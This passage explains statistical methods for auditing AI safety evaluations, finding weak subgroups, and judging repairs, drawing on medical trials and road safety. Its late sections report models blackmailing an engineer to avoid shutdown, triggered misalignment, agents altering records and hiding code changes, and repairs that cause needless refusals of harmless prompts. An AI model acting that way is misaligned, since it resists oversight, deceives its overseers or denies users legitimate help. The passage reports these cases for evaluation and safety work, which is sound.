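where δ is a gap chosen in advance. Take q as 90%, the overall pass rate in the 400-prompt test, and δ as 15 points. A failure then multiplies the wealth by 0.25/0.10 = 2.5, and a pass multiplies it by 0.75/0.90 = 0.83. If the true failure rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.83 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. If the system does better than that, the auditor expects to lose.

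A running total like this is called an e-process. If the model's null is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the auditor stops, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor can reject the null as soon as the total reaches 20.

| Prompt | Category the auditor chose | Result | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Privacy | Pass | 0.83 |
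| 2 | Privacy | Pass | 0.69 |
| 3 | Fraud | Fail | 1.74 |
| 4 | Fraud | Fail | 4.34 |
| 5 | Fraud | Pass | 3.62 |
| 6 | Fraud | Fail | 9.04 |
| 7 | Fraud | Fail | 22.61 |

The auditor gave up on privacy after two passes and could stop after seven prompts. Neither decision needs a correction, because the auditor placed each bet before seeing its result. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which uses the same threshold to rank models, notes that products of such bets stay valid at any stopping point, unlike p-values.

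Reaching a wealth of 20 in seven prompts is lucky. If the true failure rate in fraud were 25%, it would take around 35 prompts on average, about as many as the fixed plan uses. Even if an auditor had bet in advance on the worst category's original 20 prompts, the five failures and 15 passes would have brought the wealth only to 6.3.

The size of the bet also matters. At a true failure rate of 15%, a long series of these bets will usually reduce the auditor's wealth, even though this rate exceeds the 10% limit. The average multiplier is 1.08, but a few very lucky runs account for the gain. Zhou and colleagues therefore also let the auditor estimate the failure rate from earlier results and adjust each bet. Another version divides the starting wealth among bets that begin at different times, so that losses during an early search don't reduce the wealth available for later bets.

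Testing the auditor's null requires bets in the other direction, which can begin only at item m. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this null can do better than chance before then, because the auditor might still find something until the budget runs out. If the bets compare an accuracy of 95% with one of 90%, each pass multiplies the wealth by only 1.056, so reaching 20 takes at least 56 consecutive passes. The two nulls can't both be true, so running both tests needs no Bonferroni correction.

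### Two experiments

For the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues took 448 questions from GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, and simulated whether a system answered each one correctly. The required accuracy was 85%. Biology and physics met it in every version of the experiment. Chemistry fell short in three versions, with accuracy ranging from 25–40% in the severe version to 60–77% in the mild one. In a fourth version, chemistry accuracy was 92–96%, so no subject fell short. The main auditor was a set of small neural networks that learned to predict accuracy from a question's text and chose questions from the 5% of the pool with the lowest predicted accuracy. The researchers ran each version 100 times, with at most 250 questions per audit.

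The version that combined adjustable bets with several starting times detected the weakness most often. An auditor that already knew where the weakness was could confirm it with 15 to 25 questions. No method reported a weakness in the system that had none. But auditors that sampled evenly across known groups, or that used 30 questions to learn where to look and then stopped learning, often passed systems that were bad at chemistry.

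The second experiment used real errors. A language model had extracted 28 categories of social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from 81 clinical notes, giving 2,268 comparisons with human annotations. Overall agreement was 88%, but agreement by category ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100%. With the required accuracy set at 83%, the same betting method again did best among the methods without advance knowledge. Its auditor had no access to the category labels but still sampled inaccurate categories much more often (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84).

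Both tests made the auditor's task fairly easy. Chemistry made up 42% of the GPQA questions, and 11 of the 28 clinical categories were below the required accuracy. A single weak category among 20 would be harder to find.

### What an adaptive audit can't establish

The first experiment shows the main danger, which is that a weak auditor can pass a flawed system. A pass means only that this auditor didn't find a bad subgroup, and Zhou and colleagues warn against treating a weaker auditor's pass as proof that the system is sound. The two nulls become exact opposites only for an auditor that is certain to eventually find a bad subgroup if one exists, and only as the budget grows without limit.

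A rejection also shows only that a bad subgroup exists. It doesn't estimate the subgroup's failure rate or identify it exactly. The auditor in the table had four failures in five fraud prompts, but that doesn't justify reporting a failure rate of 80%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) can test candidate values of a model's score by betting against each of them, but the method requires the probability with which every question was chosen, and an auditor who follows hunches can't supply it.

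The model's null covers any large enough set of inputs, whether or not they have anything in common. Suppose the system always fails the same 10% of prompts, scattered evenly across the categories. Those prompts form a subgroup with an accuracy of zero, so the model's null is false even though no category is weak. A rejection then means that the auditor could predict failures somehow, perhaps from the prompts' wording. Because q is a fixed bar, the audit will also reject the null for a system that fails too often everywhere. An adaptive audit therefore works best as a search. The team can look at what the chosen prompts share, write that down as a slice, and confirm it with a fixed plan.

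### What medicine asks of a subgroup claim

Medical researchers have the same problem when a treatment seems to work only in some patients. The best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. The Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group's *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"* lists the trial's deaths by star sign.

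| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 |
| All others | 654 | 869 |
| Everyone | 804 | 1,016 |

In one trial, aspirin seemed to raise the odds of death by 9% among Geminis and Libras and to lower them by 28% among everyone else. The investigators included this analysis to show how misleading subgroups can be. The p-value for the difference between the two groups is surprisingly small, roughly 0.002 or 0.003. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would lower the significance threshold to 0.0008. In an earlier trial, ISIS-1, the heart drug atenolol had a significant benefit only for Leos in the first day or so, and only for Scorpios by day 7.

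Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) turned such lessons into a checklist called ICEMAN in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*. They collected 36 candidate criteria from 150 publications, and a panel of experts reduced them to five questions to ask about a single trial. The manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (2020), gives thresholds for the answers. All five questions also apply to AI evaluations, and we can use them on the worst category of the 400-prompt test.

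| ICEMAN question | Equivalent for an evaluation | The worst category of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | Did the team name the slice as weak before seeing the results? | Definitely no |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Did the slice look weak in an earlier, independent test? | Unclear |
| Does a test make chance an unlikely explanation? (p ≤ 0.005 is the strongest answer) | Does the slice differ from the rest of the test? | Chance is likely (p = 0.039) |
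| Did they test three or fewer factors, or correct for the number? | How many slices did the team or its software examine? | Definitely no |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut points? | Who chose the limit for "long" or "hard" prompts, and when? | Doesn't apply |

Under the manual's guidelines, a claim with two answers of "definitely no" usually gets low credibility at best, meaning a 25% to 50% probability that the effect is real. The star signs would rate no higher, despite getting the strongest answer on the third question, because a small p-value can't make up for the lack of a prediction. Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary and that nobody has yet checked the ratings against replications.

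Having a checklist hasn't fixed how trials analyze subgroups. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* found that nearly half of large cancer trials from 2004 to 2020 presented subgroup results, fewer than 1% controlled the risk of false alarms, and most of the claims scored low or very low on ICEMAN.

Evaluators can usually check a suspected weakness by writing more prompts, while a new medical trial takes years. Attempts to replicate subgroup findings in medicine are extremely rare, so people using ICEMAN have to judge most claims from a single trial. One of ICEMAN's examples is a trial that tested more than 20 factors and suggested that surgery on the neck arteries was less beneficial for patients on low doses of aspirin. When a later trial assigned the doses at random, the low-dose patients did better.

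ICEMAN also relies on the random assignment of treatment in a trial, which makes treated and untreated patients within each subgroup alike on average. In an evaluation, two harm categories contain different prompts, and nothing ensures that they are equally hard. An evaluator has to add questions about difficulty, testing effort and faulty scoring. Matched edits come closest to a trial, because the same request appears with and without the suspected feature. If a team finds that spreadsheets cause more failures for fraud than for other crimes, that is a subgroup claim in the medical sense, and ICEMAN's five questions apply to it almost unchanged.

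## Choosing what to fix

Teams often start by fixing the worst category in the failure table. In the 400-prompt test, a perfect repair of that category would remove only 5 of the 40 failures, lowering the overall failure rate from 10% to 8.75%. The lasting benefit could be smaller. If the category's true failure rate is 10%, the system will fail on about two of every 20 such prompts, so a perfect repair would lower the overall rate only to 9.5%.

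If the failures have a general cause, a general fix could apply to all 40. A fix that prevented an eighth of them would remove five, as many as there are in the worst category, and one that prevented half would remove 20. When Chung and colleagues introduced Slice Finder, they noted that a model is probably bad overall if its loss is unacceptable both in a slice and in the rest of the data.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a remedy that worked broadly. After safety fine-tuning, two models that locate objects in images refused harmful requests in every harm category, with the lowest refusal rates near 86% and most above 95%. The remaining failures were concentrated in requests to harm robots or property. It is better to consider a narrow repair at this stage, when general failure no longer obscures local weaknesses.

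Category labels are also a poor guide to causes because, as Huang and colleagues point out, grouping failures by topic mixes different kinds of error. A team should therefore read all 40 failures and sort them by what went wrong. If 16 of them, spread over eleven categories, involved requests disguised as office work, fixing that problem could prevent three times as many failures as completely fixing the worst category. The team would first have to check that the model fails more often on disguised requests than on others.

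A false weak spot can even lead to a harmful fix. Zeng and colleagues found that 19.5% of the Chatbot Arena requests in the group where GPT-4 seemed weak at ethical communication were toxic, compared with 4.7% overall. When only one of two answers was toxic, voters preferred the toxic one 87% of the time in that group and 51% overall. A developer who trained GPT-4 to win those votes would have made it less safe.

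### Scores that improve without a repair

A team that repairs its worst category and retests it will usually see a better score, even if the repair did nothing. Suppose the category failed five of 20 prompts, but its true failure rate is 10%. We should then expect two failures in 20 fresh prompts, and the chance of fewer than five is 96%. The score will often improve even if the category really is somewhat weak.

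| True rate, unchanged by the repair | Expected failures in 20 fresh prompts | Chance of fewer than five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 96% |
| 15% | 3 | 83% |
| 25% | 5 | 41% |

Regression to the mean can also make a harmless repair look damaging. The two categories with no failures in the first test would each have an 88% chance of at least one failure in 20 new prompts. A team that saw these failures after the repair might blame the repair.

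Road engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because they put speed cameras where many crashes have happened. Maher (2013), in *Statistical Advice*, reviewed how Scotland measured the effect of its cameras and described an earlier British evaluation in which fatal and serious collisions at camera sites fell by 54%. Of those 54 percentage points, 34 came from regression to the mean and 10 from the general decline in collisions, leaving only 10 for the cameras. A separate study covered 906 treated sites. Collisions there fell by 43% compared with the period used to choose the sites, but by only 23% compared with a later period between selection and treatment.

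The best way to check whether a repair to an AI system worked is to run the repaired and unrepaired versions on the same fresh prompts. The luck that made the category look bad in the first test can't favor either version in the new one. Medical researchers can only approximate this. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, which discusses pain trials, suggests giving each patient the treatment and the control at different times, but this may not be feasible when a treatment has lasting effects. A developer who keeps a copy of the old system can test both versions without that problem.

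Rerunning only the original 20 prompts is a weaker check. It avoids the random variation from drawing new prompts, but a system repaired by training on those prompts or close copies could pass without improving on any others.

If the old system is no longer available, unrepaired categories can show whether something else changed, such as the judge or another part of the system. But those categories must also have looked bad in the first test. Without any repair, we should expect the worst category to fall from five failures to two and the other 19 categories together to rise from 35 to 38. Comparing the worst category with all the others would make a useless repair look even better. The two categories with four failures are a fairer comparison, because they should also fall to about two each. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* makes the same point about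 health programs, whose apparent benefits are easy to misread without an equivalent comparison group.

When no fair comparison is available, Maher recommends replacing the original count with an estimate that combines it with the number of crashes expected for that type of road. This is a form of partial pooling. One example site had eight crashes where a model predicted 6.1, and the combined estimate was 7.6. An evaluation team could likewise combine the observed failure rate with the rate it would expect from the prompts' difficulty.

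### A rule for ranking repairs

A category's failure rate is only one of the things that determine whether a repair is worthwhile. A simple rule is

priority = requests × severity × excess failure rate × chance of success / cost

"Requests" means how often users send prompts in the category, which may be very different from the category's share of the test. "Severity" means the harm from a typical failure. The rule uses the excess over the ordinary failure rate because a fix aimed at a local weakness can't be expected to remove failures with a general cause. For a general fix, the team should instead use how many percentage points the fix would take off the failure rate across all requests.

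The worst category's raw failure rate is 25%, which is 15 points above the overall rate of 10%. Its pooled estimate is 15%, which is only 5 points above the overall rate, so its priority falls by two-thirds. The other numbers in this table are invented to show how such a drop can change the order of priorities.

| Repair | Requests a month | Severity | Reduction if it works | Chance of success | Weeks of work | Priority |
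|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst category, using the raw rate | 1,000 | 1 | 15 points | 50% | 1 | 75 |
| Worst category, using the pooled rate | 1,000 | 1 | 5 points | 50% | 1 | 25 |
| General remedy | 20,000 | 1 | 1 point | 50% | 2 | 50 |
| Rare but severe harm | 20 | 1,000 | 2 points | 50% | 1 | 200 |

Fixing the worst category ranks above the general remedy under the raw rate but below it under the pooled rate, even though the general remedy takes twice as long and removes only a tenth of all failures.

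The repair in the last row ranks first, although it would prevent only about one failure every five months on average. Its rank depends on the severity score, which is a judgment. If the team lowered that score from 1,000 to 100, the priority would fall to 20 and the repair would rank last, so it is worth checking whether the order holds under other plausible scores. Past requests are also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because people who find an attack that works can repeat and share it.

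### Training on the weaknesses a search finds

The rule assumes that a repair aimed at a weakness helps more there than general training would. Zeng and colleagues tested part of this assumption with EvalTree, their method, which uses a tree of skills to find a model's weaknesses. It identified nine weaknesses in Llama 3.1 8B on the MATH benchmark and five in DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. For each model, GPT-4o mini then wrote 128 training problems with answers, each aimed at a randomly chosen weakness.

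For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on 128 problems written from a general description of the benchmark or from weaknesses that two other methods had identified. They repeated the training five times for each approach.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before training | After training on EvalTree's weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on MATH | 48.7% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on DS-1000 | 29.2% | 36.9% |

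EvalTree's data produced the largest gains of these approaches on both benchmarks. On MATH, its gain was 2.5 times that from the general description, which implies a lead of about 2.2 points, or 22 of the 1,000 test questions. The reported error bars cover differences between training runs but not the choice of test questions, so they understate the uncertainty in that lead. A different way of building the tree gave a similar result on MATH but only 33.4% on DS-1000.

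The paper reports accuracy only for each whole test, so we can't tell whether the models improved on the named weaknesses or everywhere. This matters because EvalTree may not have identified local weaknesses. It flagged groups of problems where accuracy was significantly below 40%. DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy on the whole DS-1000 test was only 29.2%, so a group could easily fall below the threshold even if the model did no worse on it than on the rest of the test.

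Narrow descriptions may also have led GPT-4o mini to write more varied or harder problems, which could help with every topic. The other two methods supplied specific descriptions too, so they partly control for this. A stricter control would be to train the model on problems from groups in EvalTree's tree where it was already strong. If that helped as much, the benefit wouldn't come from targeting weaknesses.

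*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) gives clearer evidence for targeted training because it reports results for each weakness. For each of a small language model's nine worst types of grammar question, the researchers replaced 1% of the training data with sentences that used that kind of grammar. The model improved substantially on eight of the nine. A control model trained with 1% random synthetic data instead scored about the same as the original. Regression to the mean would have raised the control's scores too, so it doesn't explain the gains.

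Weaknesses can also be specific to a model. *Learn from Weaknesses* (2026), which trained small AI agents to use computer programs, found that training data helped an agent most when it was based on a report of that agent's own weaknesses rather than another agent's. Performance in two programs rose over the first few rounds of training and then fell. The researchers suggest that more rounds help only while the new tasks match the agent's remaining weaknesses, which is a reason to test again before each round.

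### Side effects of narrow repairs

A narrow repair can affect more than its target. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) studied repairs that change a model's internal activity as it runs, without retraining it. They began with 50 harmful requests that each model had answered. For each request, they wrote 19 harmful variants and ten harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. They measured how often the repaired model refused the harmful prompts and how often it still answered the harmless ones, and tested its general knowledge with MMLU.

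| Repair method and model | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST on Llama 8B | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.07 points |
| CAST on Gemma 4B | 18.2% → 58.5% | 98.8% → 76.8% | −0.52 points |
| AST on Gemma 4B | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | −17.20 points |
| AdaSteer on Mistral 7B | 32.2% → 77.2% | 99.2% → 96.0% | −11.85 points |

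A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the large rise in needless refusals in the first two rows. In the last row, the repair had little effect on similar prompts but caused a large loss of general knowledge. A team therefore needs to test both harmless prompts close to the repair and unrelated tasks.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation for similar side effects in models retrained to refuse harmful prompts. The harmful prompts in the training data also contain innocent words and phrases, and the model learns to refuse other prompts that contain them. If the worst category in the 400-prompt test were a false alarm, retraining the system to refuse harmful prompts in that category could still make it refuse legitimate questions on the subject.

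Retraining a model, even on harmless data, can also weaken its refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), 84 of 138 models fine-tuned on such data became at least 10 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests. A team that retrains a model to fix a weakness in chemistry or coding should therefore repeat its safety tests in every category.

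### Repairs that fix only the test

Sometimes a repair doesn't generalize far enough. Anthropic had found that Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. The average rate of bad behavior across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned about ethics lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses lowered it to about 1%.

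However, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce bad behavior in separate automated audits. The researchers got the same improvement on the original tests by training on very different conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This dataset had 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), about 1/28 the size of the largest test-like set. Training on it also led to better results in the audits.

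Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat and rarely covered AI agents using tools. The weakness was therefore much broader than blackmail, though it may still have been local to one type of use. They think training directly on the test is sensible for some narrow problems, such as a particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). But when failing the test is a symptom of a wider problem, such training can remove the symptom that would have revealed it.

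*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can leave bad behavior in place but confine it to particular contexts. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on bad security advice presented as teaching material. The resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 29.8% of the time when a prompt contained a contextual trigger. Training on responses the model had generated itself eliminated the effect in this setting. A developer can guard against such problems by keeping some tests entirely out of the repair process and varying the context of the prompts.

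### Weighing a false alarm against a missed weakness

The most visible effect of a false alarm is wasted work, but the repair may also cause needless refusals and give false assurance. A report that the team has found and fixed the system's weak spot suggests that the other categories are safe, although in the 400-prompt test they contain 35 of the 40 failures. A missed weakness leaves users exposed to harm that the developer could have prevented.

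How sure a team should be before it acts depends on the relative size of these costs. If missing a real weakness costs R times as much as repairing a false one, and the repair would work, it is worth making when the probability that the weakness is real exceeds

1 / (1 + R)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 17% if missing a weakness is five times as bad as the other error, and to about 5% if it is 20 times as bad.

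Suppose the team counts a weakness as real if the true failure rate is above 20%, twice the overall rate. Under the pooling model with a Beta(4, 36) prior, the worst category has a 14% chance of being that weak. The team should repair it immediately if a miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it would be five times as bad. A statistical test with the usual 5% threshold would give the same result in both cases.

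The team can also collect fresh prompts before deciding. This is often much less work than a repair, and a few dozen prompts are enough to check for a large weakness. If the possible harm is serious, the team can add a temporary safeguard while it tests, such as human review of the affected requests. The safeguard should be easy to remove if the weakness turns out to be spurious.

### Responding to one severe failure

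A single verified failure can justify action if the harm is severe. Suppose one of the 40 failures contained working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen and was the only failure in its category. That category's failure rate would be 5%, half the average, so ranking categories by failure rate would put it near the bottom. But someone who finds the same prompt may be able to get the same instructions, so the developer should block that route and look for the cause without waiting for a precise failure rate.

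The problem may extend beyond biology. If the prompt worked because it presented the request as a translation exercise, the same trick might work for explosives or fraud. The team should try it in other categories, and also try other ways of asking for the same biological information. If the trick works across categories but other biology prompts fail, the fix should target the trick. If many different prompts succeed in biology and fail elsewhere, a fix specific to biology makes more sense.

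In later case studies, Anthropic describes AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. It presents such cases as concrete starting points for developers to measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. The blackmail scenarios served the same purpose. A developer who had treated blackmail as the whole problem would have missed the wider gap in training.
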